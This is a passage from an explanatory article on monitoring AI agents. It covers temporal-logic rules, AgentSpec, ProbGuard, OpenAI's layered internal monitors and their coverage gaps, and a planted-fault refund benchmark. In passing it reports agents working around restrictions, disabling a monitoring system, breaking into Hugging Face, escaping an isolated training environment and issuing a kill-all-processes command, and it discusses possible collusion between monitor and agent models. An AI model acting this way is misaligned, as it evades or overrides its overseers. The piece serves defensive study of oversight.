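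The gateway's own records served as the answer key, so its perfect scores aren't an experimental finding. The scores also apply only to calls that passed through the gateway, about 80% of those in the simulation, because it doesn't record calls that bypass it.

Mishra and Sharad also ran a small test with real tool calls. The delegation fields added 247 bytes to each record, and the gateway delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. By their count, typical investigative searches needed 1 to 3 steps instead of 6 to 14. Delays may be longer in larger deployments.

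### Combining inside and outside records

In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues explain why records of single calls are more common than records of interaction, reasoning and permissions. A logging tool can take a call's inputs, outputs and timing directly from the running program. An interaction is harder to capture because the record must link agents that may run in separate systems. Reasoning appears in a log only if the agent exposes it, and permissions appear only if some component attaches them to the action. If the log lacks this information, later analysis can only infer it.

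The survey also found that most logging methods work from inside the agent program or its framework. It lists four that record at a boundary, including AgentSight and the gateway by Mishra and Sharad. Only two of the four combine these records with detailed context from inside the agent, and one of those two keeps the agent's stated intentions, evidence and changes of plan alongside the system operations visible from outside.

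Shared IDs would make it easier to combine inside and outside records. Wong and Chen suggest matching the records by trace ID wherever programs pass it on, and inferring the match only where they don't. Mishra and Sharad's gateway record already has optional fields for this. If the shop filled them in, an investigator could go from the gateway's record of the refund to span s12 in the agents' own trace. If the shop had also recorded content, the investigator could then find the records agent's mistake there.

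## Formal rules checked against recorded agent runs

An investigator who knows the $480 refund was wrong can search the trace for the mistake. Nobody does this for the thousands of refunds that look normal, so a shop that wants to catch the next overpayment needs a check that runs on every trace. A rule-based check can cover a single tool call or the order of events across a whole run.

### Two rules for the refund

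The simplest rule checks a single call, for example "no refund above $1,000". The lamp refund would pass, and a limit low enough to stop it would also block refunds to customers who return a whole $480 order. Detecting the error requires comparing the refund with the price that `lookup_order` returned three steps earlier, so a useful rule has to take earlier events into account.

Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for verifying agents. The refund rule needs only two operators. ALWAYS means a statement holds at every step of the run, and ONCE means it holds now or held at an earlier step. The arrow means "if … then".

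```
Policy rule:  ALWAYS ( issue_refund → ONCE lookup_policy )

Price rule:   ALWAYS, for every amount a:
              issue_refund(a) → there is a price p such that
                                ONCE item_price(p) and a ≤ p
```

The policy rule forbids a refund before an agent has looked up the returns policy. The price rule forbids a refund above the price of the returned item. A small adapter program would create the event `item_price(48)` from the result of `lookup_order`. If a customer returned several items, `p` could be the price of the wrong one, so a real rule would also match the item's ID.

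A monitoring program can check each rule with a small state machine, which changes state when a relevant event arrives:

| Step | Event | State for the policy rule | State for the price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Policy not read | No price |
| 1 | `lookup_policy` | Policy read | No price |
| 2 | Coordinator asks for "the amount" | Policy read | No price |
| 3 | `lookup_order` returns 48 and 480 | Policy read | Price is 48 |
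| 4 | Records agent reports 480 | Policy read | Price is 48 |
| 5 | Coordinator asks for a refund of 480 | Policy read | Price is 48 |
| 6 | `issue_refund(480)` | Policy read, so the refund passes | 480 is more than 48, so the refund fails |
| 7 | Coordinator tells the customer | Passed | Failed |

Each machine stores one fact instead of the whole trace, so the check needs little memory. The price rule fails at step 6, although the records agent made the mistake at step 4. To catch the mistake at step 4, a rule would have to extract the amount from the text of a message. An investigator can therefore learn from the alarm that the refund exceeded a known price, but not which agent confused the figures.

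If the trace doesn't record content, the price rule has no figures to compare, but the policy rule still works because it needs only tool names. If the payments agent loses the trace ID, both rules would fail on every refund, including the correct ones, because neither lookup would be in the same trace as the refund.

Some rules concern the future, such as "every refund is eventually followed by a message to the customer". A monitor can't declare such a rule broken while the run continues, because the message may still come. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks temporal rules on tool calls and evaluates rules like this one only after the run ends. Basic temporal logic can't express some other requirements. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, gives the example of a limit on the false-positive rate over a rolling window, which needs a language that can count and do arithmetic.

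### Running rules live with AgentSpec

A rule that runs after step 7 can only report that the money has gone. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for rules that act during the run. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions, called predicates) and an enforcement (what happens if all the conditions are true). Their own example asks the user to confirm any money transfer to someone outside the family. A version for the shop would be:

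```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    !is_within_item_price
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". AgentSpec can run rules before an action, after the action returns a result, and when the agent finishes. At step 6 it would pause the call to `issue_refund`, evaluate the predicate and ask a member of staff whether to go ahead. Other enforcements stop the run, carry out a preset action or ask the model to reconsider.

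The rule above is short because the difficult part is in `is_within_item_price`, which somebody has to program separately. In a multi-agent system, that function also needs the right history. The records agent called `lookup_order`, so a function that reads only the payments agent's history would find no item price.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and wrote rules for each category. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the program didn't contain the fault the instruction asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless. For a simulated household robot, rules cut the rate of completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten hazard categories, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. These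 results cover only risks that the rule writers knew about. Evaluating the predicates took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent.

How a rule is enforced also affects how well agents follow it. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models on artificial tasks with strict procedures. In one setting, their system blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it. Five models followed the procedures better with this setting, and two strong models did slightly worse. A stricter setting, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, led to the worst compliance for four of the seven models because the agents had no chance to recover.

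*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that a run that complies with the rules before a tool call still complies after it. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions hold, checks every proposed call and releases only those that keep the trace within the rules. If the system finds no such call within a set number of attempts, it returns an error. The proof covers only the rules that somebody has written, so with the policy rule alone, the $480 refund would be compliant.

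### Replaying recorded runs

Rules written for one set of tasks may do worse on runs that the rule writers didn't design. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied general rules to runs that other researchers had recorded. They converted each run into a list of events and checked one collection with MonPoly, an existing program for checking temporal rules. They checked the other runs against the same rules with their own program. They ran no agents during the study, so the results cover only detection. An agent might behave differently after a live rule blocked it.

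Most of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The main analysis used 6,803 GPT-4o runs. Of these, 1,931 ended in harm, such as a payment to the wrong person, 4,749 contained a failed attempt to cause harm, and 123 were ordinary. A second benchmark, STAC, supplied 483 sequences of tool calls that each end in a harmful action.

The researchers wrote five rules, which require an earlier approval before an agent does any of the following:

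- deletes or cancels something
- switches off a protection
- moves money
- sends or shares data
- changes a setting or operates a device

They also tried two narrower rules. One flags a transfer only if the payee doesn't appear in earlier account data, and the other flags an email only if the recipient doesn't appear in earlier directory data.

| Runs and rules | Harmful runs flagged (recall) | Ordinary runs flagged (false-positive rate) |
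|---|---|---|
| All AgentDojo tasks, five approval rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Banking, five approval rules | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Travel, five approval rules | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Banking, money rule only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office tasks, sending rule only | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks, unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |
| STAC, five approval rules | 71.8% | No ordinary runs |

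A false-positive rate of 29.3% is too high for the rules to block calls automatically. If 1 run in 100 were harmful, precision would be about 2%, or roughly one real case for every 42 alarms a reviewer opened. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the five rules only to select runs for human review. Still, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the harmful AgentDojo runs, and at that call in another 17.7%.

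The false alarms came mainly from missing data. None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval event, so a rule that requires approval before a transfer flags every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. The banking figures reflect this problem, because an agent that handles payments moves money in both good and bad runs, and the rule flags both.

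The rules about payees and recipients use information that the traces do contain, and temporal logic changed the results for these rules. In banking, the payee rule removed nearly half of the false alarms but also lost about a ninth of the detections. This comparison included only 25 ordinary banking runs for GPT-4o, so the researchers repeated it on 700 ordinary runs from many models, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. They also found that the list of known payees should include only results of lookups that the agent itself made, because other text in a trace may be unreliable. This restriction changed neither the false alarm rate nor the detection rate.

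The recorded data could not test several kinds of rule that a company might want:

- **Approval of a specific action.** An AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, at the start, so the user has no opportunity to approve a proposed action. In STAC, approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases.
- **Time limits.** A company may want consent to expire after 24 hours, or no more than two adjustments to a device within six hours. The benchmarks record the order of calls but no times.
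- **Changes of state.** None of the benchmarks records in structured form what a tool call changed.

The researchers tested time limits on logs they wrote themselves, and MonPoly gave the expected verdicts. This shows that the notation can express such rules, but the test did not measure recall or false-positive rates for real agents.

They propose that future traces record twelve fields for each event: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval ID, session ID, the state before, the state after, and how much to trust the source. OpenTelemetry's conventions already cover times, tool names and agent names, but not approvals.

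Agent traces can include the missing fields. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents talk with simulated customers, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs include the customer's permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench doesn't label harmful runs, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure detection.

### ProbGuard and the probability of staying safe

The price rule fails when an agent is about to overpay, and a live check can still stop the payment at that point. In other settings, a check that late is of little use, such as when a car is about to collide and can no longer brake in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk that an agent will break a rule later in the run.

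ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that a run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

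Suppose the shop has 200 past refund runs and tracks whether the amount under discussion exceeds the item price. The amount exceeded the price in 20 runs, and 18 of those ended in an overpayment. The other 180 runs had no overpayment. At the start of a new run, the estimated probability of ending without an overpayment is therefore 182 out of 200, or 91%. When the records agent reports 480 for a $48 lamp, the estimate falls to 2 out of 20, or 10%. If the monitor is set to intervene when the estimate drops below 90%, it would do so at step 4, two steps before the price rule fails.

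ProbGuard can also add one to the count of each transition that experts consider possible, so that those absent from the past runs don't get a probability of zero. In this example, that would raise the 10% to 3 out of 22, or 14%.

The early warning depends on someone choosing to track how the amount compares with the item price. If the shop tracked only which tools the agents called, the faulty run would look like a sound one throughout, and the estimate would stay near 91%.

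The researchers tested ProbGuard on a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 past runs of the task and compared several thresholds:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
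| Warn the agent and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes but left nearly nine in ten tasks unfinished. Warning the agent preserved most of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds.

ProbGuard was also tested in a driving simulator, whose control software doesn't use a language model. It warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though a hundredth of a second is too short to be useful. Higher thresholds gave longer warnings in some scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds, but the false-positive rate rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. A company would therefore have to tune the threshold on its own safe runs before relying on the monitor.

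ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee about the accuracy of its estimates, but 30 runs are too few for it to apply. For the household tasks, the full guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, it would hold only if the chosen facts captured everything relevant about the past. If two runs share a state but one contains an earlier mistake that will matter later, ProbGuard gives both the same estimate.

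### A cheap monitor that did not transfer

The rules so far concern particular tasks. A developer might prefer general warning signs that apply to any agent, such as repeated errors. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested a monitor of this kind, which makes no model calls and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace. It has three layers:

1. **Errors.** The monitor withholds the agent's answer after a second failed or malformed tool call.
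2. **Uncertainty.** It logs words in the agent's reasoning that suggest doubt, but takes no action.
3. **Unsupported numbers.** It withholds an answer that contains a number absent from every tool result.

Gurram compared the monitor with random withholding at the same rate, because withholding answers, even at random, always reduces the number of wrong ones that reach users.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding answers at random at the same rate would have lowered it to 37.1%, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. The error layer seemed to do better than chance, since the same model without the monitor was wrong on 85% of the tasks where that layer withheld an answer, compared with 56% of all tasks. The layer for unsupported numbers did worse than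 chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

The advantage disappeared on three open-weight models, where the monitor's choices were no better than random. With one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, 29.9% of the answers the monitor let through were correct, compared with 44.7% of all answers without the monitor.

Even the GPT-4o-mini result did not hold up when Gurram re-scored the runs against the results that the tools should have returned. The original scoring had compared answers with short reference texts, many of which described the task without giving the correct answer. Of 186 tasks on which the monitor had withheld an answer, the model without the monitor was wrong on 100, while random withholding would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the gap may come from variation between runs, but Gurram withdrew the earlier claim that the monitor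 helped every model that used tools.

The error layer also depended on how the test system presented its tools. The system showed agents the tools' names but not their input formats, so agents made many malformed calls. When Gurram supplied the formats, the layer reacted to only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random.

The lamp refund would pass both active layers because no call failed and the number 480 appears in a tool result. Gurram tested a similar fault by replacing one correct input in an agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as a different city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The error layer reacted 3.2% of the time on runs with this fault and 3.5% of the time on the same tasks without it.

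### Writing rules and keeping them correct

Once a rule is written, a program can check every run against it with little computation and give the same verdict each time. Kekatos and colleagues ran the five approval rules on STAC with four checking programs, including one from an independent team, and all four flagged the same 347 sequences. Each alarm names the rule and the event that broke it, so a member of staff can compare 480 with 48 without having to trust the program.

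Agreement between programs shows that they apply a rule in the same way, but the rule may still be wrong. Kekatos and colleagues originally recognised approvals by searching tool names for fragments such as "ack", short for "acknowledge". Those letters also occur in "Slack", so their program counted `invite_user_to_slack` as an approval and ignored every later risky action in the run. When they corrected this, recall on the messaging tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. Any checking program would have repeated the mistake, because the list of events it received already contained the error.

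Language models can help write rules, with similar risks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun asked OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, to write AgentSpec rules from a tenth of the risky cases. On the remaining cases, o1's rules caught 87% of the risky programs. For the household robot, they had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. Some rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring and so stopped the robot from watering plants. A domain expert would notice either mistake quickly, but someone has to review every rule, and do so again when the tools change.

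People can review only the rules that someone thought to write. Of the 483 harmful sequences in STAC, 136 ended in an action outside all five rules, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar. The shop could add the price rule after its first overpayment, but a refund to the wrong customer would still pass if the amount was right. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm also lay in the meaning of a text or in how the agent used a tool's result. Rules about the order and inputs of tool calls can't assess that, which is the main reason to have a language model read the trace as well.

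## OpenAI's model-based monitor of its internal coding agents

OpenAI uses a language model to check the work of the coding agents its employees use. The company described the system in March 2026, after five months and tens of millions of runs. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, calls these agents a particularly sensitive test case. They can reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind OpenAI's safeguards, and in some cases try to change those safeguards.

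The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules.

### How the March system worked

1. **Collect the record.** When an agent's session ended, the monitor received the whole conversation: messages from the user, the developer and the agent, tool calls and their outputs, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts).
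2. **Judge it.** GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, read the record and looked for suspicious behaviour.
3. **Rank it.** The monitor gave each suspicious case a category and a severity level.
4. **Alert people.** All this happened within 30 minutes of the end of the session. Staff from OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams then investigated the more serious cases.

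This monitor had far more information than a default OpenTelemetry trace provides, but it might still have failed to flag the $480 refund. The records agent made an honest mistake, and a monitor that looks for deception or broken security rules is unlikely to catch one.

The mistake would also be hard to see in any single agent's conversation. The coordinator's conversation shows that the customer returned one lamp, but not what the lamp cost. The records agent's conversation contains both 48 and 480, but if the coordinator asked only for "the amount", it doesn't show which figure the coordinator needed. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have to read the two conversations together.

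### What it found

No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. Agents mostly misbehaved by trying to work around restrictions that blocked the user's goal. In one of the March cases, OpenAI found that its own developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents less frequent but didn't end them. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported a more serious development in October.

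Assigning a category can involve guessing the agent's motive. In one case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually began replying with text written as instructions to whoever was asking. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but a reader in the public discussion of the announcement thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. The two interpretations could lead to different categories for the same record.

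To estimate how much the monitor missed, OpenAI compared its alerts with problems that employees had reported themselves. The monitor had flagged every reported case, along with others that employees might never have noticed. This is good evidence that the monitor was worth running, but weak evidence about its recall. If employees had reported 20 cases, a monitor with 90% recall would still catch all of them about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). Employees also report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out problems that are hard for both people and the monitor to detect.

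According to Tarre, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers this test easier than real use in several respects.

### Alert volume

A monitor on this scale needs more than a low false-positive rate, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 of 10 million runs are harmful, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It would flag 90 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, a precision of about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, staff would need about 840 hours to read all of the roughly 10,090 alerts.

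Severity ranking lets staff start with the alerts most likely to matter. Suppose the monitor gives its top severity level to 60 of the real alerts and 940 of the false ones. Precision among those 1,000 alerts is 6%. The other 30 real alerts are among the 9,090 ranked lower, and if nobody reads those, the recall of the whole process falls to 60%.

A second reading removes alerts instead of reordering them. Suppose another model reads each flagged run more carefully and upholds 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones:

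| Alerts that staff read | Real | False | Precision | Harmful runs found, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 90 |
| Top severity only | 60 | 940 | 6% | 60 |
| All that survive a second reading | 81 | 500 | 14% | 81 |
| Top severity that survive a second reading | 54 | 47 | 53% | 54 |

The option in the last row takes about eight hours of staff time but drops 36 of the 90 harmful runs that the monitor had flagged. A second reading of every alert drops nine and takes about 48 hours. The benefit of a second reading depends largely on whether the second reader makes the same mistakes as the first. If it upheld half of the false alerts instead of 5%, 5,000 false alerts would remain and precision would be 1.6%.

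OpenAI's real alert volume was lower than in this example. About 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs is fewer than one in 10,000, so the false-positive rate at that severity must have been below 0.01%. But the number of alerts doesn't measure the monitor's recall.

### Several readings in place of one

OpenAI has since built second readings into the monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a cheap first check that passes suspicious activity on to increasingly thorough automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) followed in October and numbers the stages from 0 to 3:

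| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Patterns in the agent model's internal activity | Flags possible trouble cheaply |
| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's history and the purpose of the task | Reconstructs events, and can run code in an isolated environment to check evidence |
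| 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript, network logs and other system records | Decides whether to alert a person |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes two kinds of investigator in Layer 2. Security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. Layer 3 combines inside and outside records, so an agent's claim to have stayed offline can be checked against network logs.

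OpenAI tuned the probes in layer 0 to catch as much as possible and accepts their false alarms, since later layers can remove them. Later layers can't catch a run that the probes miss, so OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to layer 1. It does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* (2026). In the invented example, the first check missed 10 harmful runs. A 5% sample would contain half of one of these runs on average, with a 60% chance of containing none, and would add about 500,000 runs to the reviewer's work. Such a sample can reveal a common blind spot but is unlikely to catch a particular rare case.

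OpenAI sends internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, directly to the model-based reviewer, bypassing the probes. It does the same with its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

Using models to read so much text takes a lot of compute. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much inference compute as the agents being monitored, though the figure varied widely by kind of work. Fixed rules such as AgentSpec's use almost no compute by comparison.

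### When the monitor and the agent are related

Soon after the March announcement, a commenter objected that OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself, and that if the model began to scheme, it might choose not to report other instances of itself. Companies monitor agents because they don't fully trust them, so they shouldn't fully trust a monitor built from the same model either.

An OpenAI researcher who had worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion. He still thought it best, for now, to rely mainly on the most powerful models. The misbehaviour OpenAI actually saw came mostly from agents fixating on completing the task or appearing to complete it. He added that several monitors, including older models, read every run.

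His argument is fairly persuasive on deliberate collusion. An agent that cuts corners to finish a programming task has no evident stake in whether another copy of the model reports a different agent. But related models may share blind spots without colluding. If the agent wrongly believes it has permission to use a colleague's password, a monitor with similar training may make the same mistake when it reads the conversation.

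Older monitors help only to the extent that they make different mistakes from the newer one. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same run 1% of the time. If they always miss the same runs, that figure is 10% and the second monitor adds nothing. Models from one company share much of their training, so the true figure is probably between the two. One participant in the discussion suggested using smaller models as cheaper monitors, but noted that OpenAI trains these on the output of larger models, so they may have the same faults.

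One could measure the overlap by planting known faults in a set of runs and counting how many each monitor misses and how many they all miss. Another reader asked how OpenAI tested its monitors against behaviour designed to avoid detection. The researcher replied that a model would first have to plan such behaviour, and that for now its written reasoning would probably reveal the plan. He called further testing a high priority. His reply holds only if written reasoning remains informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that OpenAI's own documentation for its later model GPT-6 Astra reports a substantial decrease in how informative that reasoning is.

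### Reviewing a run before it ends

The March monitor reviewed sessions only after they ended, so even if it flagged the shop's refund, the alert could arrive up to half an hour after the money had gone. OpenAI acknowledged that faster reviews would be more useful for security and could eventually lead to checks before an agent acts.

Waiting until the end is a bigger problem when agents work for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI paused employees' access after the model behaved in ways that earlier tests hadn't covered. Existing controls judged actions one at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking steps can lead to a result nobody would have approved.

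OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions while the agent is working. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false. The decision is therefore made by someone who knows what the task was for, but it depends on that person reviewing each pause properly. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

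To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The replays weren't exact, because the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. The severity judgements are also open to question. In one missed case, the agent issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The harm was small only because the command happened to time out before it took effect.

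Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode that acts earlier still. Before a tool call that needs elevated permissions runs, another model reviews it and, if it is risky, either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. AgentSpec's rules can also be applied before a call runs. In the shop example, auto-review would help only if `issue_refund` required elevated permissions and the reviewing model had access to the lamp's price.

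OpenAI's August rules make pausing the default response to its most serious alerts. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing a problem. The safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could keep working for an hour after the system surfaces the problem, plus the time the system took to detect it. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, according to its technical report on the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

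By October, layer 1 was checking internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to free up space for new text. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

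### How much of the work the monitor covers

In March, OpenAI stated that the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The rest, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups. That could still be up to 10,000 runs in every 10 million, and they aren't a random sample. Employees may build custom setups to do things the standard one doesn't allow.

The 99.9% figure counted only coding work, so it left out a larger gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the July incident, though they covered many of its advanced training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding use.

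OpenAI then widened the requirement in stages. By August, monitoring was mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and used models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it was also mandatory for all internal use of Astra with tools. According to the technical report, OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools.

OpenAI claims that the August system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through the newer layers and estimated that they would have given more than 30 hours' warning. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for that kind of behaviour, so the replay is probably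 weaker evidence of how they would perform in a new kind of incident.

On 22 October, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gave an outside estimate of coverage after a three-week exercise with another group, Redwood Research. It estimated that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) specifies that this range is highly uncertain and applies to traffic through the Responses API, an interface that programs use to call OpenAI's models. For internal Codex traffic, the figure was 99.2%.

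The Codex figure is the better comparison for OpenAI's 99.9%, and the two are similar. The lower range covers other agent work, where up to a quarter of the traffic may have been unmonitored. A week later, OpenAI said it monitored all internal Codex traffic. It also reported monitoring every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, and most work by other models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

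### Privacy

A monitor that judges intent needs the fields that OpenTelemetry advises developers to leave out by default. OpenAI's approach in March was to have a model read everything and show people only the conversations that looked problematic. By the company's own figures, moderate alerts exposed fewer than one conversation in 10,000 to human review. That is much less intrusive than having staff read a random 1% of sessions. But the full text still has to pass through the monitoring system, and the company has to control access to whatever it keeps.

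The March system applied to OpenAI's own employees. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced similar monitoring for customers who use Astra-class models. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review a paused task before it continues. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If the shop built its agents on this API, a false alarm could stop a return after the refund but before the coordinator had told the customer. The shop's software would then have to work out which steps were already complete.

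## Rules and model judges tested on the same agent runs

OpenAI can't measure how many harmful runs its monitor misses, because nobody has labelled every real run as harmful or harmless. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults, because they then know which runs are faulty and at which step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in 300 runs of a simulated refund desk, added 100 sound runs, and tested a set of rules and four model judges on all 400.

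### The runs, the rules and the judges

The desk has one agent and seven tools, which find a customer, look up an order, read the refund policy for an item, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply to the customer. A written procedure sets the order of these steps, but the tools don't enforce it. `issue_refund` pays any amount up to the order total, even if the agent never checked eligibility, much as a real payment service would.

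In the 400 runs, the agent is a fixed script that always follows the procedure. To plant a fault, Mohammadi changed one step of a sound run and replayed it, so the tools responded to the change as they would have in a live run. Each of six faults appears in 50 runs:

| Fault | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that it made up |
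| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the order total although the check authorised less |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and tells the customer it is looking into the matter |
| False promise | Handles the case correctly but adds an invented promise to the reply |

The first four faults leave the reply to the customer exactly as it was in the sound run.

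A program checks each run against eight rules. It flags a run if:

1. a tool call uses an email address, order number, product code or amount that appears neither in the request nor in an earlier tool result
2. the agent checks eligibility for an order it never looked up
3. the agent issues a refund without a successful eligibility check
4. the refund differs from the amount that the check authorised
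5. the refund is for another customer's order
6. the desk has already refunded the order
7. the reply is missing, repeated or not the last step
8. the run contains neither a refund nor an escalation.

Mohammadi counts this program as the first of five judges. The other four use language models:

- The **reply judge** reads only the request and the final reply. It runs on Qwen2.5 14B, a model with 14 billion parameters.
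- The **step judge** uses the same model but reads every step and checks it against the procedure.
- The **small step judge** has the same instructions and runs on Llama 3.1 8B.
- The **voting judge** runs the step judge three times, with some randomness, and takes the majority verdict.

Both models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a workstation. They are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so a current model might well do better as a judge.

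### What each judge caught

| | Rules | Reply judge | Step judge | Small step judge | Voting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented argument | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Skipped check | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong amount | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early stop | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
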